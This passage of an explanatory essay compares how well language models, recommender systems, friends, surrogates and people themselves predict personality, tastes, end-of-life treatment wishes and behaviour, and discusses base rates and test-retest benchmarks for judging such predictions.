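In *Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan announced that AI could predict personality "as or even more accurately than those closest to you", but acknowledged further down that Wright and colleagues had not tested it against friends or family. The researchers had compared the models' results with levels of agreement from earlier studies, as did Ringwald and colleagues. The average correlation for Ringwald's models was 0.42, close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that earlier research had found for ratings by people who knew the person. Doctoral trainees in clinical psychology had also interviewed these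 participants and rated them on the same kinds of problem. The models' ratings were related to what the interviewers found, but the researchers used the interviews as a second standard for judging the models and did not compare the models' accuracy with the interviewers'.

This comparison favours the models in a way the Facebook study did not, because the diary instructions asked people to describe what had happened, how they behaved and how they felt. Someone who spends two weeks recording their worries has already given the model much of what they would put in a questionnaire. The model is then partly converting one self-report into another, and a friend who heard the same recordings might do equally well.

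The models were worse at tracking changes within one person. Ringwald and colleagues found that the models' ratings of whether someone was having a worse day than usual had an average correlation of 0.28 with people's own ratings. The models' ratings related to other measures, such as stress and relationship problems, in much the same way as self-reports did, except for antagonism and anankastia (rigid perfectionism). Few people like to describe themselves as antagonistic, so by Vazire's account the self-reports of antagonism, rather than the models' ratings, could be inaccurate.

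Zhu and colleagues got their highest correlations by training GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants and testing it on the rest. The correlations were 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. Results for extraversion were less stable, differing between two training runs with identical settings, and almost every method predicted openness poorly. Without this training, a newer model, GPT-5 mini, did poorly. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that zero-shot models did worst and that results improved with more customisation.

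The high figures may partly reflect who the participants were. They came from five earlier projects, on firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other local adults. The interview questions differed between projects, so a trained model could identify a firefighter from the first few lines and predict the average score for firefighters. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, this alone would produce a positive correlation, even if the model could not distinguish between individual firefighters.

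The highest correlations, 0.76 to 0.87, come from Cao and Kosinski (2024), *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, which compared ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures with the average ratings from 600 people. The study used the people's ratings as the standard for judging the model, so it did not test which was more accurate, and the public figures did not rate themselves. A language model can pick up a politician's reputation from news coverage, and that reputation may be quite different from how the politician behaves in private.

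*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* asked participants to rate the accuracy of two profiles of themselves, one from a conversation and one from a 50-item questionnaire. They gave both about 4 out of 5. Yet the two methods agreed only moderately, and their average scores differed for agreeableness and extraversion. Some people must have accepted two rather different descriptions of themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence that either one was right.

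## Tastes and treatment wishes: algorithms against people close to the person

In the Facebook study, no husband or wife judged the same person as the computer. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for people's tastes and medical treatment wishes, and the algorithm has usually been more accurate. In both cases it could use many other people's answers to the same question, which the friend or spouse did not have.

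### How a recommender predicts a taste

Systems that recommend films, books or music often use collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's ratings from other users' ratings. It needs no information about what the items are like or who the users are. The method assumes that if two people have often given the same ratings before, one person's rating of a new item predicts the other's better than a stranger's would (*Enhance Large Language Models as Recommendation Systems with Collaborative Filtering*, 2025).

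Suppose Maya has rated four jokes on a scale of 1 to 5, and a system has to predict her rating of a fifth joke. Three earlier users have rated all five.

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Joke E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Leo | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ines | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Tom | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The system first measures how closely each user's ratings of jokes A to D rise and fall with Maya's. Leo's and Ines's ratings both correlate with Maya's at 0.9, and Tom's at −0.9. The system then predicts that Maya will give joke E a 4.5, the average of Leo's and Ines's ratings. The average of all three users' ratings would have been 3.3. Real systems use far more people, give closer matches more weight, and correct for people who rate everything generously.

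This method works directly on the stored ratings. Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths (2020), in *Recommendation as Generalization*, contrast it with methods that first fit a simpler model to the ratings. One common method, matrix factorisation, gives each user and each joke a short list of numbers. The system predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results. It chooses the numbers that bring these predictions as close as possible to the ratings it already has. One of a user's numbers may end up reflecting how much they like puns, even though the system has no information about what a pun is.

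Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, divide a rating into four parts:

rating = general appeal of the item + how generously the person rates + match between this person and this item + chance

Chance includes things like the person's mood that evening. With enough ratings, a system can estimate the item's appeal and the person's generosity precisely, but it can estimate the match only from what the person's earlier ratings reveal. A close friend may know more about the match but has to guess the item's general appeal, perhaps from their own reaction.

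### The joke experiments

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that their recommender systems judged what would make someone laugh more accurately than strangers or that person's friends and relatives did. They chose humour as a test because it should favour people who know each other.

Sunstein described one of the experiments in a column for Valley News (2016), three years before the paper came out. The researchers recruited 61 pairs of people who were visiting a museum in Chicago together, most of them friends or relatives. Each person rated the same 12 jokes, then saw their partner's ratings of four of them and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight. The recommender also used four ratings, but it had learned from 454 people how ratings of some jokes relate to ratings of the rest.

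The algorithm picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time and the humans 57%, according to a Forbes article on the published research, quoted in *It's No Joke*. Forbes reports that the study had 75 pairs and 33 jokes, and that 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years. The number of pairs may differ from Sunstein's because the researchers recruited more people before publication. If the task was to pick the funnier of two jokes, guessing would score 50%, so the humans did seven points better than chance and the algorithm 11. The algorithm's lead is small, but Sunstein reports that the algorithms also won several other contests involving thousands of people.

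In the museum experiment, the partner and the algorithm both had four of the person's ratings. The partner had also known the person for years, while the algorithm had hundreds of other people's reactions to the same jokes, which turned out to be more useful. Someone who has known Maya for ten years may never have heard Maya respond to a joke about lawyers, and most of what a friend knows, such as Maya's job or worries, has little to do with Maya's taste in jokes.

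However, the algorithm's lead may have come partly from having data on how funny people in general found each joke. A system that predicted each joke's average rating for everyone would not distinguish between people, but it might still beat a friend who had to guess which jokes most people like. With films, for example, average ratings did better than personalised predictions when Chen and colleagues tested both on pairs of films that the same person had rated differently. The average ratings put 62% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 56% for the personalised predictions of MovieLens, a film-rating site run by a University of Minnesota laboratory.

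Friends do better when they can choose what to recommend. *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends*, an early test of six book and film recommenders that included Amazon's, found that users' friends consistently gave better recommendations than the systems. A friend can pick a book by an author the person has praised, and the friends' suggestions mostly reminded people of interests they already had. The systems' suggestions were more often new and unexpected. In the joke experiments, by contrast, friends had to predict reactions to every joke the researchers had chosen.

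### Unusual tastes

Collaborative filtering should work less well for people with unusual tastes, because few other users resemble them. Krishnan and colleagues (2008) compared it with active MovieLens members, who looked at another member's ratings and predicted how that member would rate other films. The algorithm was more accurate on average, though some people beat it. According to Bourgin and colleagues, even strangers could outperform the recommender for atypical users.

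One possible reason is that people know what films are about. Someone who sees that a member loves both silent comedies and martial arts films might guess that the member enjoys physical stunts, even if nobody else on the site shares that combination of tastes. The human judges in this study didn't know the members personally, so any advantage they had came from general knowledge.

A language model has some of the same general knowledge and can use a written description of a person's tastes. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* compared predictions from such descriptions with collaborative filtering. The descriptions gave substantially better predictions when the system had little data on a user, and remained competitive as it gathered more. This is plausible because a user who writes "I like slow films but hate sad endings" has given the system information it might otherwise need dozens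 of ratings to work out.

### The person's own forecast of a taste

Unlike the joke experiments, which compared the algorithm with other people, Chen and colleagues compared several algorithms with the person whose tastes were being predicted. Between March 2023 and May 2024, MovieLens showed members film titles and asked how they expected to rate those they had not seen. Members ignored almost 99% of these prompts, but they made about 26,000 forecasts and in 551 cases rated the film at least a day later.

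The researchers compared these forecasts with MovieLens's own predictions and with recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. The strongest algorithm, a combined model, used all the others' predictions along with facts about the film and the member.

| Predictor | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own forecast | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
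| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Collaborative filtering from similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's predictions | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

People predicted their own ratings more accurately than any of the algorithms. They were also better at predicting the part of a rating that the film's appeal and their own generosity did not explain, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with at most 0.47 for the algorithms. Adding people's forecasts to the combined model reduced its squared error by 26%, so the forecasts contained information that the rating data lacked. For example, a member might have disliked the trailer, or loved the director's earlier films without rating them.

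The algorithms came closer to matching the person when the task was to rank one member's films. The trained recommenders were five to eight points behind, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also did as well as people or slightly better on 238 films that members said they had not seen but had rated at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. Most of these films were old and popular, and the members had rated an unusually large number of others, so the algorithms had plenty of data.

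These 238 films also help to rule out the possibility that people did well only because they rated films to match their own forecasts. The ratings already existed when people made these forecasts, yet the correlation between the two was still 0.67. The comparison could also be biased because members mostly watch films they expect to like. They later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. People kept their lead when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of forecast that rarely led to a rating.

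The evidence suggests that a good algorithm predicts a person's tastes more accurately than a friend does, but usually less accurately than the person does. No study here tested all three on the same items, and jokes may differ from films. People can see a film's title and cast before they forecast how much they will like it, but telling them what a joke is about would spoil it.

### Relatives' predictions of treatment wishes

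Doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient whether to attempt resuscitation. If the patient has left no written instructions, they often turn to a relative or partner, known as a surrogate. Under the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers ask people who can still decide for themselves what treatment they would want in hypothetical medical situations, and ask their relatives to predict the answers.

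Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of this kind from 1966 to 2005 and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes about 68% of the time. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) summarise the review in *I Wish I Knew* and add that surrogates often assumed the patient shared their own wishes. Surrogates may still have been more accurate than physicians.

A figure of 68% means little without the modal-answer baseline. Meier and colleagues' own study makes a rough comparison possible. They used a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 and over, each of whom had a partner in the same survey. People stated their own wishes about three treatments and predicted their partner's:

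- 63.3% wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped.
- 94.6% would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain the ability to make decisions.
- 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms.

Someone who knew only these percentages and always predicted the majority's answer would be right about 72% of the time. The partners averaged 1.9 correct answers out of three, or 63%. On life-prolonging treatment, they were right 81.3% of the time, compared with 94.6% for someone who always predicted the majority's answer.

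But partners could also answer that they had no idea, which the study scored as incorrect. On average, they predicted wrongly on about 22% of the questions, which leaves about 15% where they made no prediction. When they did make one, they were right about 74% of the time, roughly the same as the baseline. So living with someone gave people little or no advantage over knowing what most people want.

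More than 80% of the respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who were more confident were somewhat more accurate. It is less clear whether discussing the wishes improves accuracy. *Awareness of Partner Preferences for End-of-Life Aspects and Treatments* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 573 older Swiss adults, people whose partners had discussed their wishes tended to predict them better. Meier and colleagues cite other research in which such conversations made little difference to accuracy and mainly made surrogates less likely to say they did not know.

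### Patient preference predictors

If the most common answer is about as accurate as a partner, a model that also uses the patient's characteristics might be more accurate than both. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a model, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, sex, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then learn how the characteristics relate to the wishes. When a patient could no longer decide, doctors would enter the patient's characteristics and get a probability for each option. If 80% of similar people had refused a treatment, the model would give about an 80% chance that the patient would refuse it.

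In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on data produced by or about the patient. Marchegiani, who has proposed an alternative, calls this data the patient's digital footprint. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) compare the system to a "digital psychological twin", but they had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype.

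The closest thing to a test of the idea is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025), which used other methods. Starke and colleagues trained three models on data from 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues used. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in health records, and a third also used people's stated values and preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want CPR more accurately than the person's partner did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

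This result is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that 65.2% of the older adults surveyed wanted CPR, so predicting yes for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time. The best model was only about five points more accurate. The samples were not identical, so the true gap could be slightly larger or smaller.

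The model also has an advantage over the partners because it always gives an answer, while they could say they did not know. In Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, the hosts put the partners' score at around 58%. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 27.3% of partners predicted the CPR wish wrongly, which suggests that the remaining 15% or so had no idea. If those partners had all guessed that the person wanted CPR, and the people they were guessing for had typical wishes, the overall score would have risen to about 67%, removing most of the model's 12-point lead.

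The podcast's hosts also say that demographic facts such as age and sex influenced the predictions more than people's values did. If so, even the personalised model relied heavily on what similar people want, so its accuracy is weak evidence that a computer can work out an individual's wishes.

Tests of language models leave the same doubt. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gave GPT-4 examples of a patient's choices between two treatments, which differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost, and had it predict further choices. The 50 patients were all simulated from the answers of real people who had had cancer. GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* points out that the simulated patients in this earlier work had similar preferences, so a model could do well by learning what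 the average patient chooses.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn how individuals differ in their moral choices about who should receive a kidney. Giving the models examples of a person's choices brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82% of that person's other choices, so the examples contained enough information about the individual, but the language models did not use it well. Earp and colleagues propose training the model on a patient's data, which may work better than putting a few examples in a prompt. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, doubts that a model good at predicting other kinds of preference would also be good at predicting medical ones.

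All of these tests treat a person's answer to a hypothetical question as correct, but that answer may rest on a mistake. Only 9.3% of the older Swiss adults knew how rarely a 70-year-old survives to leave hospital after receiving CPR outside it. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. A model trained on the survey would therefore learn, in part, what people want when they overestimate their chances of survival. Partners asked to match the survey answers face the same problem, but a partner at the bedside can consider what the doctor says about the odds.

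### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

Some critics object to preference predictors even if they are accurate. They argue that a prediction based on age and sex does not respect a patient's autonomy, because it ignores the patient's own values and reasons. Suppose most people of an 85-year-old patient's age and background refuse CPR, and a model therefore predicts that the patient would too. The prediction is correct, but the patient would refuse because of a religious belief that the model has no data on.

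Earp and colleagues designed the personalised predictor partly to meet this objection, since it would use the patient's own words and history. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later worked on the Swiss test, replied that more personal data would not be enough. In their view, respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying that person's reasoning, and doing so depends on knowing them through a relationship and a shared history.

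Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understanding" means. A computer may be able to follow how a person's values lead to a choice, but a language model probably cannot understand those values if that requires consciously grasping them. They also point out that people do not always reach their preferences by reasoning, so there may be no chain of reasons to reconstruct.

The objection applies to many surrogates too. A husband who wants CPR himself may assume that his wife does, and be right, without having considered her reasons. If surrogates often decide this way, as the 2006 review suggests, it may be a mistake to prefer them to a model on the grounds that they understand the patient.

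Still, a patient's reasons matter for predicting their wishes accurately as well as for respecting them. Two patients might both refuse CPR, one on religious grounds and the other for fear of brain damage. If doctors could rule out brain damage, the second patient might change their mind. A daughter who knew about the fear could take this into account, while a model that had learned only to predict refusal would wrongly predict it here too. This is much like Meehl's broken-leg case, but here the exception depends on why the person holds the preference.

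*Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no hospital had put a preference predictor into clinical use in the 18 years since the idea was first proposed. It attributes this more to the predictors' design than to their accuracy. The proposed systems predict a few general preferences and apply them in every setting, while a family in intensive care has to make specific decisions as the patient's condition and outlook change.

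Asking people in advance would avoid much of the guesswork. Sharadin suggests that governments or health systems could give people strong incentives to write advance directives, which record their treatment wishes while they can still decide. Earp and colleagues discuss Ballantyne and Style's proposal to combine this with prediction, in which the model would draft the directive and the person would correct and approve it. The person could reject a wrong prediction before anyone acted on it, although some people might simply sign whatever the model had written.

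## People's forecasts of their own behaviour against base rates

MovieLens members predicted their own film ratings more accurately than any of the algorithms did. People are worse at predicting what they will do, especially when the act is generous or takes effort. For some acts, a forecaster who knows only the base rate makes fewer mistakes than the people themselves.

### Forecasts of generous acts

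People typically expect to behave better than their peers. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, tested whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of others. For one study, according to the news report *Science behind holier than thou* (2010), they questioned about 250 students roughly a month before an American Cancer Society charity daffodil sale and followed up a couple of days after it. Dunning says that 83% of the students predicted they would buy a daffodil and that they expected 56% of their peers to do so, but only 43% bought one.

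The students' forecasts were 40 points too high for themselves and 13 points too high for their peers. Players in a laboratory game, where each could cooperate with a partner or betray them, also overestimated themselves more than others. Of these players, 84% said they would cooperate and they expected 64% of others to, but 61% did. The voting study described earlier fits the same pattern.

Some people predict their own behaviour fairly accurately. At a summer school on Mallorca, researchers asked children how many sweets they would give to other children, then asked them to donate a week later. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller,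 2008) reports this difference across three studies. The business school IESE describes research on runners in which those who expected to do worse than average predicted their own times fairly well but expected too much of their competitors. Applying the same correction to everyone's forecasts could therefore make some groups' forecasts less accurate.

### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, even when one knows that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. Those who finished during the study had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 56. Fewer than a third of the students finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted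 assuming everything went as badly as possible.

The students' best guesses had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so those who expected to take longer usually did. Adding three weeks to every forecast would have removed the average underestimate without changing the students' order. It would not necessarily have made individual forecasts more accurate, because many students finished within about 10 days of their best guess and a few ran very late. The students' worst-case dates were much less biased than their best guesses, but both missed by about 23 days on average.

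In a second study, students predicted when they would finish schoolwork such as essays and lab reports. Those with a deadline had 12.9 days to do the work, expected to finish in 5.9 and took 11.0. The deadlines correlated with completion times at 0.82, while the students' forecasts for all their school projects correlated at only 0.36. Someone who knew only the due dates could have predicted the completion times better than the students did.

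This advantage comes from knowing about the assignment rather than the student, and students can use the same information. In another of the studies, students wrote down their deadline just before making the forecast. Their forecasts then correlated at 0.81 with the completion times, close to the 0.91 for the deadlines.

### Why the forecasts are too optimistic

Buehler and colleagues asked some students to think aloud while making a forecast. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would get done, 7% were about past projects, and 3% were about problems that might come up. Similarly, Epley and Dunning found that participants readily used the base rate to predict what others would do but were unwilling to apply it to themselves.

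*Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* (Helzer and Dunning, 2012) compared students' predictions of their own exam scores with their peers' predictions of those scores. The students gave more weight than their peers did to the score they were aiming for, and less to their past results. This explained why the peers' predictions were less optimistic and more accurate.

Reminding people of their past behaviour is not enough to correct their optimistic forecasts. Simons, in *Unskilled and optimistic*, found that bridge players knew their past results and how good they were relative to others, but still expected to do better than they did, even after feedback. Buehler and colleagues had some students recall when they usually finished assignments, which was about a day before the deadline, but their forecasts for a new assignment were about as optimistic as those of students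 who were not asked to recall anything. The bias disappeared only when students also had to describe how the new assignment could follow the usual pattern. Even then, the forecasts missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 without any prompting, because some students now finished later than they had forecast and others earlier.

People also expect circumstances to affect others more than themselves. *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment by Balcetis and Dunning in which a researcher knocks over a box of jigsaw pieces. Students put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group. They predicted that other people's rate of helping would fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, the rate fell from 50% to 23%. The students predicted the size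 of the drop well, but overestimated the rate of helping by more than 20 points in both situations.

Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, found that adults overestimated their chances of finishing personal projects. They asked shoppers leaving a hardware store how likely they were to finish a home or garden project within 30 days. The shoppers gave themselves a 92% chance on average, and 75% finished. The researchers also telephoned people about a household project or leisure activity that they hoped to complete within three months but had not started. These people gave themselves a 67% chance, and 31% finished. Older people were no more realistic than younger ones.

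In both groups, some people rated the likely obstacles and competing demands before making their forecast, but this did not make them less optimistic. People had not underestimated the obstacles either. When the researchers telephoned again three months later, people rated the effect of obstacles about as highly as at the start. Poon and colleagues conclude that people base the forecast on how strongly they intend to act now, and allow too little for how often people fail to act on their intentions. In the telephone survey, people with stronger intentions were more likely to finish, but the difference was smaller than their forecasts implied.

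An earlier experiment by Koehler and Poon separated the effects of intentions and circumstances. They asked people how likely they were to take part in an online survey for a student's research. Telling people their help was crucial raised their forecasts but had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey began substantially increased participation but had little effect on the forecasts.

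### Forecasts of enjoyment

People can also misjudge how much they will enjoy something. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw information about the person they were going to meet. Others saw only how much another student had enjoyed a date with that person, and predicted more accurately. The same thing happened when students predicted how they would feel about another student's assessment of them. Most participants wrongly believed that information about the event itself would be more useful.

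A single stranger's reaction is a very small base rate, but it reflects what the experience is actually like, whereas a student looking at a profile has to imagine it. The advantage of the stranger's reaction probably depends on the student knowing little about the experience. MovieLens members, who had years of experience with films, made much more accurate predictions than the average rating did.

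### Telling apart those who will act

Forecasts that are too high on average can still separate the people who will act from those who won't. In *The mixed blessings of self-knowledge in behavioral prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that self-predictions were more biased than predictions by peers but better at separating the two groups. This makes sense if people know how their own plans differ from other people's but overestimate how often any plan succeeds.

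Other studies have found no such advantage. In Helzer and Dunning's research, self-predictions and peer predictions correlated equally with the outcomes, and the two were also nearly equal in the voting study mentioned earlier. But the peers in the voting study had five pieces of information that each voter had supplied about their own view of the election, such as how interested they were in it. The study therefore shows that someone else can use a person's self-knowledge about as well as the person can.

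In some comparisons, other people predicted a person's results better than the person did. Dunning cites research in which supervisors' and peers' ratings predicted surgical trainees' final exam results better than the trainees' own ratings did. In the US Navy, peers' ratings predicted early promotion better than officers' own ratings did. But promotion depends partly on what other people think of an officer, which gives peers an advantage they would not have in predicting whether the officer will go running tomorrow.

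In a 1981 review, *The Relative Accuracy of Self-Predictions and Judgments by Others in Psychological Assessment*, the psychologists Sidney Shrauger and Timothy Osberg concluded that people's assessments of themselves predicted later outcomes at least as well as psychological tests and other people's judgments did. This is compatible with the daffodil study, because a correlation does not fall when everyone's forecast is too high by the same amount.

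Outsiders' forecasts are not always less biased than people's own. Buehler and colleagues told observers when a student expected to finish a computer assignment and when it was due. They also gave the observers the student's plans, past completion times, or both. On average, the students finished 1.3 days later than they had predicted and 1.7 days earlier than the observers had predicted. The observers were also no better than the students at predicting which students would finish first.

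### How often each forecast is right

A base rate gives the same prediction for everyone, but it can still be right about more people than their own forecasts are. Suppose 100 students match the rates in the daffodil study, so that 83 say they will buy a daffodil and 43 do. Even if every buyer said yes, the other 40 who said yes would be wrong, so at most 60 students can be right. If the forecasts were unrelated to behaviour, about 45 would be right (43% of the 83 who said yes and 57% of the 17 who said no). Predicting "no" for everyone would be right 57 times. The table gives the same calculation for the voting study.

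| Out of 100 students | Daffodils | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would | 83 | 90 |
| Did | 43 | 61 |
| Correct self-predictions, at most | 60 | 71 |
| Correct self-predictions, if unrelated to behaviour | 45 | 59 |
| Correct if everyone gets the group's most common answer | 57 | 61 |

The two cases differ because of how many students went against the base rate. Predictions that go against what most of the group does improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Only 43 of the 100 students bought a daffodil, so the 83 who said yes were going against the base rate, and at most 43 of them (52%) can have been right. The students' predictions were more accurate than predicting "no" for everyone only if at most one of the 17 who said no went on to buy one.

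In the voting study, only the 10 students who said they would not vote made a different prediction from the base rate. If more than half of them stayed at home, the self-predictions were more accurate than the base rate. Beating the base rate in this study takes much less self-knowledge.

Vallone and colleagues (1990) found that when people predicted against the relevant base rate, their accuracy was very low and they were often much too confident. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, this research and a companion set of studies covered more than 10,000 judgments and found overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15%. That figure includes predictions about other people, so asking a friend instead would not necessarily solve the problem.

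These calculations also unfairly favour the base rate, because nobody knows it until the event is over. The students in the daffodil study thought that 56% of their peers would buy a daffodil. A forecaster who relied on that estimate would have predicted "yes" for everyone and been right only 43% of the time. To do better, the forecaster would need records from a similar drive and have to assume that this year's students were much like last year's.

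### Combining the two

Counting right and wrong answers ignores how sure people are. Poon and colleagues asked for probabilities, which allow a finer comparison. For each person, we take the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the person finished and 0 otherwise, and square it. The average of these squares is lower for better forecasts, and a forecaster who gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.25. It depends on both bias and correlation:

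average squared error = bias² + F² + O² − 2·r·F·O

Here F is the standard deviation of the forecasts (how widely they vary), O is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The last three rows of the table come from applying this formula to Poon and colleagues' published figures. The combined forecast starts from the base rate and moves up or down according to how far the person's own forecast is above or below the average forecast.

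| | Hardware shoppers | Telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 92% | 67% |
| Share who finished | 75% | 31% |
| Correlation between forecast and outcome | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Squared error of people's own forecasts | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Squared error of the base rate | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Squared error of the combined forecast | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The shoppers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the base rate. In the telephone survey, people's forecasts were much less accurate, mainly because they were 36 points too high on average. The combined forecast was the most accurate in both groups, but only slightly better than the base rate. It would probably do slightly worse with new people, because the calculation sets and tests the adjustment on the same people.

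In the telephone survey, the combined forecast lowers a person's own forecast of 90% to about 41%, and one of 30% to about 14%. The more confident person's predicted chance of finishing is still nearly three times as high. An algorithm that ignored people's forecasts would lose this information.

A forecast could use a person's own record instead of the group's base rate, but that record can also mislead. In one study, students who remembered usually finishing a day before the deadline completed a computer assignment much earlier than that, so forecasts based on their memories would have been too pessimistic.

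The accuracy of a forecast also depends on which group the base rate comes from. Someone who hopes to paint a fence resembles the people in the telephone survey before buying the paint, and the hardware shoppers afterwards. A forecaster who didn't know about the purchase could use 31% when 75% would be closer. Machine learning models can take many such facts into account at once, and researchers have compared these models with job seekers' own forecasts.

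## A person's own consistency as a benchmark

People often answer the same question differently when asked again. Park and colleagues put the same General Social Survey questions to 1,052 Americans twice, two weeks apart, who repeated 79.5% of their answers on average. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy with this test-retest agreement. This comparison is the basis for reports that a simulation is "85% as accurate" as the person it imitates.

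For answers on a scale, researchers usually report the correlation between answers on the two occasions instead of the share of answers that people repeat. This correlation is an estimate of reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that is stable rather than noise. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, the two tests are usually 7 to 14 days apart, and a correlation of 0.8 is good evidence that a measure is reliable.

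### Normalised accuracy

The usual way to make the comparison is to divide one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = model accuracy / test-retest agreement

A problem with this benchmark is that a predictor can score high without knowing anything about the individual. On Park and colleagues' questions, guessing the most common answer is 59.3% accurate, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 75%. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a measure that gives credit for near misses. Predicting each person's answer from the average of other people's answers to the same question reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while a language model with detailed information about each person reached 89.0%.

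A better score counts only the improvement over the baseline:

corrected score = (model accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (test-retest agreement − baseline accuracy)

The table applies both formulas to the earlier example of 100 workers offered a weekend shift.

| Predictor | Correct out of 100 | Normalised accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | 60 | 75% | 0% |
| Yes for 20 workers, 19 of them rightly | 58 | 72.5% | −10% |
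| A model with 70 correct predictions | 70 | 87.5% | 50% |
| The workers' own repeated answers | 80 | 100% | 100% |

The model with 70 correct predictions is only halfway between the baseline and the workers' own consistency. The corrected score still measures only accuracy, so it does not reflect the cautious predictor's discrimination. It also becomes unstable when people's consistency is close to the baseline. If only 62 workers had repeated their answer, the same model would have scored 500%.

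### Why a model can be more accurate than a person's last answer

Both formulas give 100% to a model that matches people's own consistency, but a model can score higher. Suppose someone eats at the same canteen every day and chooses soup with probability 0.8 and salad with probability 0.2. The choices on any two days match with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A model that always predicts soup would be right 80% of the time. Predicting that the person will repeat their last choice is less accurate because it means predicting salad after every day they had salad.

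This holds for any number of options. If a person gives each answer i with probability pᵢ, two of their answers agree with probability Σpᵢ². Always predicting the likeliest answer is right with probability p_max. No pᵢ is larger than p_max, and the probabilities add up to 1, so:

Σpᵢ² ≤ p_max × Σpᵢ = p_max

The two sides are equal only if the person always gives the same answer or is equally likely to give each answer they ever give.

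The proof assumes that the person's probabilities stay the same, that one answer does not influence the next, and that the predictor always picks the most likely answer. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because a single earlier answer may be unusual. A predictor that used the majority choice from three earlier lunches would be right about 74% of the time. Goldberg's formulas had the same kind of advantage over the psychologists.

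Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected enough repeated answers to show how large the gap can be. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of these cases twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers differed from the person's most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, any two of their answers agree only about 68% of the time, as in the canteen example, but predicting their usual answer would be right 80% of the time. If they depart from it 6% of the time, two answers agree about 89% of the time, and predicting the usual answer would be right 94% of the time.

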